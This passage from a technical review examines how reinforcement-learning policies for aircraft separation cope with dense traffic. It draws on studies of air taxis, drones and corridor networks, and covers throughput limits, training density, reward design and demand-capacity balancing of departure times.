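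Secondary conflicts can even be useful. In the 2020 study, versions of the policy trained with an added penalty for conflicts or for time spent in conflict had fewer conflicts but more losses of separation than the version penalised for losses alone. The study cites an older explanation by Hoekstra, who developed the geometric method it uses. In his explanation, a moderate number of secondary conflicts pushes aircraft outwards in a kind of wave, spreading them over more of the available airspace.

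*Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) reports the same pattern in a later hybrid of a network and the geometric method. The hybrid produced considerably more conflicts than the geometric method with fixed settings, but fewer losses of separation at every density tested, including 1.5 times the training density. Although the network's input covered only the four nearest aircraft, the geometric part accounted for every conflict within the chosen time horizon. This is the clearest exception to the general rule that learned methods lose their advantage above their training density.

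The chain becomes dangerous when an aircraft has no safe manoeuvre left. If the required separation is 50 metres, an intruder 200 metres away rules out any relative velocity that points within about 14 degrees of it, and an intruder 100 metres away rules out any within 30 degrees. Each additional intruder rules out more, whatever the policy. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when intruders change course to avoid each other, an aircraft may also discover a conflict too late for any manoeuvre to resolve it.

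### Slowing down uses up capacity

Chen and colleagues' air taxis can change only their speed. When one slows down to widen the gap in front of it, the aircraft behind gets closer and has to slow down too. Ribeiro describes the same chain reaction when an aircraft joins a stream of traffic and the aircraft behind it have to adjust.

Slowing also reduces the number of aircraft that can pass a merge point. A single stream of aircraft spaced a distance d apart and flying at speed v delivers 200v/d aircraft in 200 seconds. The next table applies this formula to the speed limits, separation distances and time window in Chen and colleagues' study. The calculation is not in their paper.

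| Speed | Aircraft per 200 s at 500 m spacing | Aircraft per 200 s at 150 m spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 knots (36.01 m/s, the maximum) | 14.4 | 48.0 |
| 65 knots | 13.4 | 44.6 |
| 60 knots | 12.3 | 41.2 |
| 30 knots | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| 20 knots | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| 10 knots (5.14 m/s, the minimum) | 2.1 | 6.9 |

At full speed and with perfect spacing, at most 14.4 aircraft can reach the merge every 200 seconds. In the busiest setting, an average of 13.3 do. The whole stream can slow by 5 knots and still carry this traffic. If it slows by 10 knots, about one aircraft too many arrives every 200 seconds, and the excess has to queue or fly within 500 metres of other aircraft. Aircraft also arrive in bunches, so sometimes the stream can't slow by even 5 knots and still carry the traffic.

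At the crossing with the third route, the average is 20 aircraft per 200 seconds, which is more than can pass at 500-metre spacing at any permitted speed. The figure of 14.4 also overstates a crossing's capacity, because two aircraft that pass through the same point at right angles, 500 metres apart along their routes, come within about 350 metres of each other. If this demand continued, no policy that controls only speed could prevent every loss of well clear, however well it was trained.

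Each simulated run has only 30 flights, so the overload is short. If the flights are divided equally between the routes, the last one leaves within about five minutes. A controller with access to the whole timetable could reduce the peak by slowing aircraft early, while they were still on separate routes. Chen and colleagues' policy has little chance to do this because it responds only to aircraft within 1,500 metres, or about 42 seconds of flight at full speed.

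High demand makes near mid-air collisions unavoidable only if the stream slows below about 19 knots at the merge or 29 knots at the crossing. At full speed, 48 aircraft could pass in 200 seconds at 150-metre spacing, far more than the traffic requires. Below the two limits, arriving aircraft have to queue, and once the queue reaches traffic that can slow no further, they come within 150 metres of each other. An advisory to slow down can therefore be right for one aircraft and still help cause a near collision several aircraft behind it.

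The throughput limit follows from arithmetic, but no one has measured how many of the learned policy's failures it causes. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of a simpler rule-based method to blockages of aircraft at minimum speed. At medium demand, with departures every 60 seconds, the averages are 6.7 aircraft at the merge and 10 at the crossing. Both are well below the limit of 14.4, so failures at medium demand would need another explanation, such as bunching or poor advisories.

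Changing speed cannot resolve some conflicts, whatever the density. Ribeiro notes that two aircraft meeting nearly head-on can hardly avoid each other without turning, since slowing down only delays the meeting. Chen and colleagues' routes merge and cross, so nearly head-on conflicts rarely, if ever, occur on them.

### Which aircraft goes first

When two aircraft approach a merge at the same time, one should speed up and the other slow down. It matters little which does which, as long as they choose differently. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which both aircraft choose simultaneously. Each cell below gives the score for aircraft 1, then the score for aircraft 2.

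| | Aircraft 2 speeds up | Aircraft 2 holds | Aircraft 2 slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft 1 speeds up** | −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, −0.1 |
| **Aircraft 1 holds** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **Aircraft 1 slows down** | −0.1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

If both aircraft make the same choice, the result can be a near mid-air collision, which has a penalty of 1. If their speeds differ only a little, the likely result is a loss of well clear, with a penalty of 0.5. Slowing down to let the other aircraft pass has a penalty of 0.1 for the lost time. These numbers simplify the rewards used in training, where the penalty is at most 0.07 per step for a loss of well clear and 1 for a near mid-air collision.

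An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither aircraft can gain by changing its choice alone. The table has two equilibria with definite choices. In one, aircraft 1 speeds up and aircraft 2 slows down, and in the other they swap roles. If aircraft 1 is speeding up, aircraft 2 scores −0.1 by slowing, −0.5 by holding and −1 by speeding up, so slowing is its best choice. But the game does not determine which of the two equilibria the aircraft will reach.

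A shared network makes this harder. If two aircraft have mirror-image views of each other, identical copies of the network give them the same probability for each action. Suppose each independently speeds up or slows down with equal probability. Half the time they choose the same action and score −1 each. The rest of the time they average −0.05, so the overall average is −0.525. No other mixture does noticeably better. In practice the two inputs usually differ a little, for example in distance to the destination, and a network could learn to use that difference to decide which aircraft goes first. But when the inputs are nearly identical, it would have to switch between opposite advisories in response to a tiny change.

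Chen and colleagues' solution is a rule they call "check ahead", which limits the network's input to aircraft in front. The leading aircraft has no aircraft to give way to, so its best choice is to speed up. The following aircraft has the leader in its input, and its best response is to slow down. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The rule leaves only one equilibrium, in which the leader speeds up and the follower slows down.

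Training converged much better with the rule than without it. The study did not measure whether confusion over who goes first causes more accidents as density rises, but that is plausible, because denser traffic brings more ties. Suppose two merging routes each independently deliver an aircraft every 30 seconds. At full speed, aircraft must reach the merge about 14 seconds apart to be 500 metres apart. About 93% of them would arrive within 14 seconds of one from the other route. The share falls to 46% if each route delivers an aircraft every 60 seconds, and to 23% if it delivers one every 120 seconds.

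The game also covers only two aircraft and one decision. Chen and colleagues simplified it this way because solving for every aircraft and every step of the flight takes too much computation. In a longer queue, an aircraft may need to slow down for the one ahead while the one behind is already at minimum speed. Under check ahead, the network receives no information about the aircraft behind, so it cannot account for this.

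Rules that coordinate two aircraft do not always extend to three or more. The geometric method used at Delft sends two conflicting aircraft in opposite directions, but when several aircraft are in conflict, some may try to escape in the same direction, as Ribeiro and colleagues explain in the study of the later hybrid. Their four-neighbour policy learned a different convention. When it controlled heading and speed, it nearly always turned right, wherever the intruders were. Two aircraft that meet head-on pass safely if both turn right, but a third aircraft on the right-hand side may be in the way. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, again without testing the idea, that this convention contributed to the policy's decline in performance in dense traffic.

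The later hybrid coordinated aircraft differently, changing speed, heading and altitude together in about half of its manoeuvres, mostly for conflicts close at hand. In nearly all the rest, it changed only speed and heading, and acted much earlier. The authors think this variety helped because neighbouring aircraft were less likely to move the same way, and it may be one reason the hybrid kept its advantage above the training density. They could not work out what determined which combination the network used.

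### What more training could change

More or better training could remove the problems caused by inexperience. A policy can practise with several intruders at once, learn to give urgent aircraft more weight in a crowd, and learn smaller manoeuvres that disturb fewer neighbours. Groot and colleagues' results show that at least some of this is possible. Training may also settle which aircraft goes first, although Chen and colleagues found it easier to remove the ambiguity from the input. Aircraft missing from the input are also a design problem, because a policy cannot learn from training where they are. It may still learn to leave a wider margin in case others are nearby.

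Training cannot raise the number of aircraft that fit through a crossing at a given speed and spacing, or create a safe velocity where none exists. Those limits change only with less traffic, a smaller required separation or a wider choice of manoeuvres. In Ribeiro and colleagues' four-neighbour study, allowing aircraft to climb and descend reduced the share of conflicts that the policy failed to resolve during training from 0.3% to 0.17%. However, all the drones had started at one altitude, and the policy in effect spread them over three layers. Much of the benefit probably came from thinning out the traffic, and it would be smaller if the layers above and below were already busy. In the 2020 study, the versions of the policy that changed altitude in about 80% of manoeuvres had more losses of separation than the version that did so only occasionally. The paper's explanation is that frequent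 climbs and descents fill the other layers, so aircraft must also avoid conflicts above and below them.

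## Can training make the policy cope with dense traffic?

Better training helps a policy cope with denser traffic, but nobody has shown that it removes the need to limit density. Very heavy simulated traffic can ruin the training. The most encouraging results from 2026 come either from tests that stayed within the training density or from air corridors that aircraft entered at a controlled rate.

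### Training at four traffic levels

Chen and colleagues trained their air taxi policy separately at four traffic levels. Three limited the flights through each bottleneck to 6, 8 or 10 per 200 seconds (the capacity), and the fourth had no limit. Training lasted 150,000 episodes and took about four hours on two graphics cards.

| Capacity during training | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Training settled after 30,000 episodes. Nearly all the remaining penalty was for time in the air. |
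| 8 | The search went on for up to 120,000 episodes. NMACs were rare, but losses of well clear were more significant. |
| 10 | NMACs were still rare, with more losses of well clear and more speed changes than at 6. |
| No limit | Penalties for NMACs made up most of the total, and the policy failed. |

Training took about four times as long when traffic rose by a third, from 6 flights to 8. For their later tests, Chen and colleagues kept the network trained at a capacity of 10, the highest at which NMACs stayed very rare. They then limited its use to a capacity of 7, so they too trained the policy in denser traffic than it was meant to handle.

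The failure without a density limit is harder to interpret. Some losses of well clear were unavoidable in such heavy traffic, but the NMACs were avoidable as long as the stream kept up its speed. Chen and colleagues used one training method and report one set of rewards, so their result shows that this method failed in heavy traffic, but another might have succeeded.

### When a near collision costs less than flying on

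Chen and colleagues warn that dense traffic can cause training to get stuck on a bad policy. In their two examples, all the aircraft hold in the air to avoid conflicts, or aircraft collide because the rewards let them avoid further penalties by doing so.

| Situation | Reward in the 2024 study |
|---|---|
| Another aircraft within 150 metres (NMAC) | −1, and the simulator removes the aircraft |
| Another aircraft at a distance d of 150 to 500 metres | −0.1 + 0.0002d per step |
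| Each 4-second step in the air | −0.001 |
| Each change of speed | −0.0001 |
| More than 1,800 seconds in the air | −1, and the simulator removes the aircraft |

An air taxi that flies a 9-kilometre route at full speed and stays clear of other aircraft receives a total penalty of about 0.06, so in light traffic an NMAC is by far the worse outcome. But an aircraft stuck just outside 150 metres from another receives a penalty of 0.07 at every step. After 15 steps, or one minute, its penalties total 1.05, which is more than the penalty for an NMAC. An NMAC would also have prevented further penalties by removing the aircraft from the simulation.

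| Distance to the other aircraft | Penalty per step | Time until the penalties add up to an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.07 | 60 seconds |
| 200 m | 0.06 | 68 seconds |
| 300 m | 0.04 | 100 seconds |
| 400 m | 0.02 | 200 seconds |

These times are not in the paper. They leave out the small penalty for flying time and the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the first figure would rise only from 60 to 64 seconds.

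An aircraft could easily spend that long near another in heavy traffic. At the highest demand, one aircraft reaches the merge every 15 seconds on average. At full speed they are about 540 metres apart, and the penalty for closeness is zero. If they slow to 30 knots and still arrive at the same rate, the gaps shrink to about 230 metres. In 76 seconds, or about 1.2 kilometres of flight, each following aircraft then accumulates as much penalty as it would for an NMAC. Removing an aircraft also reduces the penalties of those behind it, because it leaves them more room.

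The other bad policy, holding in the air, has a similar explanation. Aircraft can't stop, but one that flies the 9 kilometres at minimum speed arrives after about 1,750 seconds, just inside the time limit. Its time penalty is 0.44, less than half the penalty for an NMAC, so flying slowly looks better if flying normally often leads to an NMAC. But aircraft that depart every 30 seconds and fly at minimum speed are only 154 metres apart, so in heavy traffic flying slowly also incurs large penalties.

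The policy trained without a limit may not have learned to collide. NMAC penalties would also dominate if the aircraft tried to avoid each other and failed. The advisories issued just before each NMAC would help show which happened, as would a second training run with a larger penalty. If the NMAC penalty were 10 instead of 1, an aircraft would have to spend over nine minutes just outside 150 metres before colliding gave it a higher total reward. That is more than twice as long as the whole flight takes at full speed.

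### Why denser training worked at Delft

Groot and colleagues recommend training on traffic much more complex than the policy is likely to meet. Their best policy in dense traffic was trained at nearly seven times the density of the busiest test. Chen and colleagues partly agree, as they also found it useful to train above the density of use. They note that a policy trained on a hard scenario usually does well on an easier one, while the reverse may not hold. It is unclear why training worked at such high density in one study and broke down in the other.

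The reward may be part of the answer. A Delft drone that comes too close to another carries on flying and keeps losing reward, so it can't gain by colliding. It loses no reward by waiting, as long as the other drones stay clear.

The Delft drones can also turn and vary how fast they climb or descend, so they have more ways to avoid other aircraft than an air taxi, which has few options when it is stuck behind a slow aircraft.

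The number of aircraft that learn at the same time may matter even more. All of Chen and colleagues' air taxis follow the network as it changes in training, while most of the Delft drones fly straight. Adding more drones that fly straight makes the task harder, but the traffic remains as predictable as before.

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that this matters. The study simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each, on four merging and crossing routes near Dallas. Each company used either its own learned policy or a fixed set of rules. In one version, one company's drones were slower, accelerated less and had a shorter sensing range. The table gives the average number of NMACs per episode.

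| Drones | Both companies use fixed rules | Both use learned policies | One learned policy, one set of fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Same | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The fixed rules were the least safe option when both companies used them, but a learned policy did better alongside them than alongside another learned policy. One likely reason is that the rules stayed the same during training, so the network could adapt to them, while two learned policies each had to adapt to the other as it changed. Sharifi and colleagues describe the result more generally, as a sign that their policies can adapt.

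These results also suggest that the reward alone does not ruin training. The reward has the same shape as in the 2024 study, and in theory it gives drones a stronger incentive to collide. Just outside the NMAC distance of 100 metres, a drone loses 0.1 every 3 seconds, so half a minute there adds up to the same penalty as an NMAC. Even so, about 98% of flights finished safely when both companies used learned policies. These drones can slow to a standstill, which makes it easier to let another drone get away, and they receive a small bonus for arriving.

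The study tested only one traffic level, 20 drones, so it doesn't measure the effect of density. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that the remaining NMACs happen when very dense traffic makes the drones' manoeuvres depend on each other, but they didn't test this with more or fewer drones. None of these studies changed the reward, the manoeuvres and the number of learners one at a time, so it is unclear which factor explains the difference between the Delft and air taxi results.

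### Raising the density in steps

Another way to avoid a breakdown is to start training in light traffic and add aircraft as the policy improves, which is called a curriculum. The clearest test is the 2025 diffusion study by Li and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (not the Li of the collision avoidance study). They simulated one learning aircraft in a square of airspace 400 kilometres wide, among airliners that flew fixed routes and never reacted.

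The curriculum had twelve stages. The first had 3 other aircraft and each later stage added 3 more, up to 36. Training moved to the next stage once the aircraft had succeeded in at least 90 of the last 100 episodes. The required separation also rose, from 4.5 to 10 kilometres, so the task started easier in both respects.

In the densest test, the policy had an NMAC in 12 of 1,000 episodes (1.2%) after training with the full curriculum, and in 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) when training began with dense traffic and full penalties. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference. Starting at full difficulty also made more flights run out of time, 9.5% compared with 4.7%. Because the curriculum changed both traffic and separation, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from raising the density gradually.

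The densest test had 48 other aircraft, a third more than the maximum in training. Few other recent studies test a policy above its training density. The next table compares the full method with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that Chen and colleagues' method also draws on.

| Other aircraft in the test | Episodes with an NMAC, diffusion policy | Episodes with an NMAC, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 0% |
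| 36 (the most in training) | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 48 | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The diffusion policy was much safer at every density where NMACs occurred, but its NMAC rate still rose fourfold when traffic was a third denser than the training maximum. Some of that rise is probably because denser traffic is harder to keep separated.

The policy's design mattered more than the curriculum. A diffusion policy chooses a manoeuvre by starting from random noise and removing it in steps (ten in this case). It can give high probability to several different manoeuvres, such as turning left while climbing or speeding up at the same level. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a conventional policy centred on a single choice, NMACs occurred in 6.4% of the densest episodes. They attribute the difference to the diffusion policy having an alternative ready when its first choice is blocked, which happens more often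 in dense traffic.

All this training was for one aircraft among others that never reacted, so the results have the same limitation as the Delft results. A curriculum may also help when every aircraft is learning, but this study didn't test that.

### Practice on varied traffic

Aziz and Wei varied the traffic throughout training and also let every aircraft learn. They are at George Washington University, as are two of the 2024 study's authors. Each training episode had between 1 and 20 aircraft on two routes, which could cross at any angle, in a sector 30 nautical miles in radius. The aircraft's preferred speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots, and they could change speed by 5 knots every second or stop and hover. They had to stay 5 nautical miles apart, and an approach within 500 feet counted as an NMAC.

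The study compared an attention network of the kind described earlier with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The attention layer weighs each intruder against the ownship. A transformer also compares the intruders with each other, which could help when one of them is about to slow down for another. The table shows results from 1,000 test episodes in the training environment. Time in loss of separation is the total over all pairs of aircraft, so two pairs that are each too close for one minute count as two minutes.

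| Most aircraft in the sector at once | NMACs per episode, attention network | Seconds in loss of separation, attention network | NMACs per episode, one-layer transformer | Seconds in loss of separation, one-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 0.008 | 108 | 0.000 | 119 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.080 | 1,771 | 0.008 | 1,120 |
| 11 or more | 0.337 | 11,727 | 0.000 | 4,060 |

In the busiest episodes, the attention network had an NMAC count of about one for every three episodes, and the transformer had none. This is strong evidence that a better policy can prevent near collisions that another policy doesn't at the same density. It is weaker evidence that the transformer's true rate is zero, because few episodes were that busy. The averages in the paper imply that only about one episode in thirteen reached 11 aircraft, so even if all three trained copies of the network flew 1,000 episodes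 each, only about 225 were busy. If the true rate were one NMAC event per 100 episodes, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing none in 225.

However, the transformer did not keep the aircraft properly separated. Time in loss of separation rose from 119 seconds per episode to 4,060, which is more than an hour. Some of the increase comes from having more pairs of aircraft, since 4 aircraft form 6 pairs and 12 form 66. Some breaches may also have existed from the moment aircraft entered. Aircraft could enter as little as 60 seconds apart, and two that did so on the same route at 110 knots would be only 1.8 nautical miles apart, already in breach. But a policy can evidently avoid nearly all NMACs while breaching the larger separation far more often as traffic grows.

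The transformer avoided NMACs partly by slowing aircraft down. Aircraft spent 84% of the time within 10 knots of their preferred speed in the quietest episodes, but only 49% in the busiest. Their ability to stop probably helps a great deal. Chen and colleagues' air taxis can't fly slower than 10 knots, so the same network might do worse with them.

The reward also differs, with a penalty of 100 for an NMAC and a positive reward for flying near the preferred speed when no conflict lies ahead. By the end of training, the estimated future reward averaged about 83, so a typical aircraft would lose a large reward if it were removed, whereas in the 2024 study removal only spared it future penalties. Aziz and Wei changed the reward, the input and the network together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

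Varied training carried over to new route layouts. With 11 or more aircraft, the transformer averaged 79 seconds in loss of separation where three routes merged and 215 seconds where the merged stream then met a crossing, compared with 4,060 seconds in the training environment. Every aircraft in the two new layouts had the same preferred speed, so faster ones did not keep catching up with slower ones. The training traffic was therefore probably harder, which fits the advice from Delft.

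The result was less impressive on randomly drawn routes, where the transformer averaged 3,626 seconds in loss of separation with 7 or more aircraft, slightly more than the attention network. The simulator could remove an aircraft that was in loss of separation and able to brake to a stop, which may have prevented some NMACs that the policy would not have avoided. Aziz and Wei think that controlling only speed probably limits the policy in this kind of airspace.

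Adding layers did not help. A three-layer transformer had 0.177 NMACs per episode in the busiest traffic at the merge and crossing, compared with 0.023 for the attention network. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger network needed more training, or that it learned to collect the frequent reward for speed while accepting the rarer penalties for conflict. If the second explanation is right, a more powerful network can make a badly balanced reward more dangerous.

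No test had more than 20 aircraft, and the one on random routes had at most 10. The study therefore supports training on the full range of expected densities but provides no evidence about densities above it. Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025), in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, took a similar approach to the layout of conflicts. They used eight scenarios, from single to multiple intersections, and a ninth meant to cover every possible layout in cruise. They found that their policies could adapt between layouts, but this doesn't show whether the policies can handle more aircraft than before.

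An older result suggests that network design can give a policy some margin above its training density. Mollinga and van Hoof compared two networks in airliner traffic that peaked at two and a half times the training limit. The one with attention kept the aircraft safely apart, while the other, which combined information about neighbours more simply, had crashes. With 50% more traffic, both struggled. The run-time voting method in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* also recovered some, but not all, of the loss in heavy traffic without retraining.

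### From one corridor to a network

In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) make the broadest claim about transfer to heavier traffic. They trained a policy with five aircraft in a single corridor 200 metres wide, then used it without retraining for 10 to 40 aircraft in networks of up to 18 corridors. The aircraft could turn as well as change speed, and had to stay 150 metres apart.

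The training curriculum changed the rewards but kept the number of aircraft at five. The rewards first emphasised entering and following the corridor, and the penalties for poor separation and collisions grew later. To help the policy transfer, Aloor and colleagues described each aircraft's surroundings relative to its own heading and to the next corridor. The policy therefore receives the same input for a corridor pointing north as for one pointing east, and much the same input in a large network of corridors as in training.

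The table shows the share of time an aircraft spent less than 150 metres from another. Aloor and colleagues treat this as the time when a separate safety system would need to intervene.

| Network | 10 aircraft | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merge | 1.25% | 1.64% | 1.83% | 1.48% |
| Two merges in a row | 4.76% | 4.63% | 5.16% | 5.78% |
| A split, then a merge | 0.61% | 0.57% | 0.52% | 0.97% |
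| 18 corridors | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Aloor and colleagues' summary that intervention is needed less than 5% of the time, even in congested networks, holds for most settings, but with two merges in a row the figure exceeds 5% at 30 and 40 aircraft. In that setting, the share of aircraft that finished their routes in time also fell, from 96% with 10 aircraft to 88% with 40. Some had strayed far from their routes to keep their distance from others.

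The layout made more difference than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft with two merges needed intervention more than three times as often as 40 aircraft with one merge. Aloor and colleagues note that the merge after a split receives only half the traffic of the other merges, and the network with that merge has the lowest figures. Crowding at the merge therefore seems to matter much more than the total number of aircraft in the air.

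Even 3.3% is a lot for a system meant to keep aircraft apart. Flights in the 18-corridor network last roughly two and a half minutes, so each would spend about 5 seconds too close to another aircraft. Aloor and colleagues intend the policy to guide aircraft through the corridors and spread out the flow, while a separate tactical layer prevents last-moment conflicts. They did not include that layer in these simulations, so the results don't show whether it could keep up with the conflicts or whether its interventions would create new ones. The simulations also left out wind, sensor errors, lost communications and vehicle failures.

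The policy's good performance with 40 aircraft may also be partly due to how they entered the network. Aloor and colleagues released them at a fixed rate and enlarged the simulated area as the number of corridors and aircraft grew, so 40 aircraft were not necessarily more tightly packed than ten. In the largest network, about 14 aircraft a minute left through two exits at the peak. If they divided equally and flew near top speed, they were on average about 770 metres apart at each exit, five times the required separation. In Aloor and Balakrishnan's earlier study of a single corridor, the time aircraft spent too close together rose sharply with their number. The two studies used different policies and separation distances, but the contrast suggests that some of the good performance came from controlling the rate of entry rather than from training.

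## How does preconditioning keep density down, and does the limit hold in flight?

Before aircraft take off, preconditioning reduces traffic to a density the tactical policy can handle. Chen and colleagues do this by delaying departures through demand capacity balancing (DCB). The delays keep the planned number of arrivals at each merge or crossing within the limit, but the actual number can still exceed it because aircraft leave late, meet headwinds and slow down when the policy advises it.

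Airlines have long worked with similar limits. In a Ground Delay Program, US traffic managers give flights to an overloaded airport later departure times, so they wait on the ground instead of in the air near their destination. An Airspace Flow Program does the same for a congested region. Chen and colleagues credit such programmes with reducing delays and cancellations and improving safety. Air taxis leave less room for error because their flights are short. Bhandari, Lee and Moolchandani point out in *Quantifying Effects of Departure and Flight Time Uncertainty* that a five-minute delay is half the length of a ten-minute flight.

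### From a timetable to departure times

DCB works as follows:

1. Divide time at each bottleneck into windows, which are 200 seconds long in the air taxi study.
2. Set a capacity, C, the most flights allowed through the bottleneck in one window.
3. Predict when each flight will reach each bottleneck on its route, by adding the planned flying time to the departure time.
4. Count the flights in every window.
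5. Hold flights on the ground until no window contains more than C.

Many different sets of delays would satisfy the limit, and Chen and colleagues look for the one with the smallest total. Let Sⱼ be the planned departure time of flight j, Rⱼ its new departure time, and Tⱼᵢ its flying time from take-off to bottleneck i. Window n starts at time Bₙ and lasts W seconds. The variable ωₙⱼᵢ is 1 if flight j reaches bottleneck i in window n, and 0 if it does not. The task is to

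minimise Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ)

under these conditions:

- Rⱼ ≥ Sⱼ, so no flight leaves early.
- Rₖ − Rⱼ ≥ Δ, where k is the next flight after j from the same site, so departures are at least Δ seconds apart.
- Σₙ ωₙⱼᵢ = 1, so each flight has exactly one window at each bottleneck on its route.
- 0 ≤ Rⱼ + Tⱼᵢ − Bₙ ≤ W whenever ωₙⱼᵢ = 1, so that window is the one in which the flight should arrive.
- Σⱼ ωₙⱼᵢ ≤ Cᵢ, so no window has more flights than the bottleneck's capacity.

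Delaying a flight's departure changes when it reaches every bottleneck on its route, which changes the counts at all of them. The solver therefore has to choose all the departure times together. With thirty flights divided equally among the study's three routes, and eight time windows, it has to set 400 yes-or-no values. The number grows with every added route and bottleneck.

### A small example

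Suppose routes 1 and 2 merge and then cross route 3, as in the air taxi study. Flights on routes 1 and 2 reach the merge 100 seconds after take-off and the crossing 150 seconds after that. Flights on route 3 reach the crossing 100 seconds after take-off. The merge and the crossing can each take two flights per 200-second window, and a flight due exactly when one window ends and the next begins counts toward the later one.

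| Flight | Route | Planned departure | At the merge | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| K | 2 | 20 | 120 | 270 |
| L | 1 | 70 | 170 | 320 |
| M | 2 | 340 | 440 | 590 |
| N | 3 | 370 | – | 470 |

Three flights would reach the merge in its first window, and the same three would reach the crossing in a single later window. The next table shows how the counts change as delays are added.

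| Delay | Merge, 0–200 | Merge, 200–400 | Merge, 400–600 | Crossing, 200–400 | Crossing, 400–600 | Crossing, 600–800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| L by 30 s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| L by 80 s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| L by 80 s, M by 10 s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Holding L for 30 seconds solves the problem at the merge but not at the crossing. Holding it for 80 seconds moves it to a later window at both points, but the crossing's next window then has three flights. M is due at the crossing 10 seconds before that window ends, so a 10-second delay is enough to move M into the following window. The total delay is 90 seconds, the least possible.

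This calculation needs the whole timetable in advance. For flights that appear at short notice, Chen and colleagues have a quicker first-come, first-served rule. When an aircraft asks to leave, the software checks that the previous departure on its route was at least Δ seconds ago and that each bottleneck has room in the time window when the aircraft would reach it. If so, it releases the aircraft and adds one to the count for each of those windows. Otherwise the aircraft waits until both conditions are met.

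In the example, the first-come rule also holds L for 80 seconds. When M asks to leave at 340 seconds, the crossing still has a place in the 400–600 window, so M leaves on time and takes it. N asks 30 seconds later and has to wait 130 seconds. The total delay is 210 seconds instead of 90, because the rule cannot delay M to make room for a flight that has not yet asked to leave.

NASA's method, described in *Demand-Capacity Balancing Algorithms for Urban Air Mobility Operations* (Moolchandani and Lee, 2024), also works sequentially. It takes one flight at a time and resolves one overload at a time, from the departure site through the waypoints to the landing site. In any such scheme, the order of requests affects both total delay and how it is divided among operators. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites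 earlier work in which delays fell unevenly on operators depending on when they filed their flight plans.

### What a window count leaves open

The capacity limits how many flights arrive in a window but not how far apart they are. Bunching can be worst where two windows meet. At the air taxi study's capacity of 7, seven flights could arrive late in one window and seven early in the next. Neither window would exceed its limit, but 14 flights would arrive within 200 seconds, which is about the most the merge can handle with aircraft 500 metres apart at full speed.

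The optimisation makes such bunching more likely because the shortest sufficient delay puts a flight at the start of the next free window, as happens to L and M in the example. The spacing Δ applies only to aircraft from the same site. If DCB held one flight on route 1 and one on route 2 for the same window at the merge, it could schedule both to arrive there in the same second, and the tactical policy would have to separate them. This could also happen in the air taxi study, where the two merging routes are both 9 kilometres long and identical after the merge.

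Shorter windows would spread flights more evenly. One flight per 29 seconds is the same average flow as seven per 200 seconds, and it rules out large bunches. But an aircraft that is 30 seconds late would nearly always miss its window.

A cap on flow also keeps density down only while traffic keeps moving, because the gaps between aircraft shrink when they slow. At seven flights per 200 seconds, evenly spaced aircraft in a single stream are about 1,030 metres apart at 70 knots but only about 150 metres apart at 10 knots. The cap does not directly limit density on routes that run close together without sharing a bottleneck, or on a route that has no bottleneck.

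### How the policy upsets its own schedule

The schedule is based on fixed flying times, but every advisory to slow down makes an aircraft reach the bottlenecks ahead later than planned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these manoeuvres make DCB less effective, and they expect the errors to accumulate as networks become more complex.

At a capacity of 7, their air taxis flew on average about half a minute longer than planned in the busiest traffic. If planned arrivals are spread evenly through a 200-second window, a 30-second delay moves 15% of them into the next one. This would do little harm if every flight were delayed equally, because the whole stream would run late together. But if some aircraft lose much more time than others, they can arrive among flights from a later window. The policy may then have to slow more aircraft, making them late at the next bottleneck. Aircraft that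 were due to fly near top speed have little chance to catch up.

The first-come rule does not correct for this, because it adds an aircraft to a window at take-off and leaves it there even if the aircraft arrives in a different window. A late aircraft therefore blocks a place it no longer needs and takes up another that the software still treats as free.

The simulated collision rates include some of this drift because the aircraft changed speed after DCB fixed their departure times. The capacity of 7 is therefore a limit on planned arrivals, and the study does not report how many aircraft actually arrived in each window. The same limit may be less safe in a network with more drift than this one, which has only two bottlenecks.

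### Late departures, wind and closures

Bhandari and colleagues measured what happens to a balanced schedule when flights do not leave on time. They simulated 61 air taxi flights over two hours between seven landing sites around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each site could take two flights per 12-minute window. DCB removed every predicted overload, and the simulation then added random errors to departure times. The study extended *Accommodating Operational Uncertainty in Urban Air Mobility Operations with Strategic Deconfliction*, in which Evans, Egorov and Campbell studied a network of three sites.

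Overloads came back even when the errors had a standard deviation of only 60 seconds. At several sites the average over 100 runs was above two flights in some windows, so the overloads were not rare. When flights could leave late but not early, total delay rose by 11% with a standard deviation of 60 seconds and by 19% with 120 seconds. Allowing early departures did not solve the problem, because an early flight can overload a window just as a late one can. At 120 seconds, total delay rose by 22%, and its spread from run to run roughly doubled.

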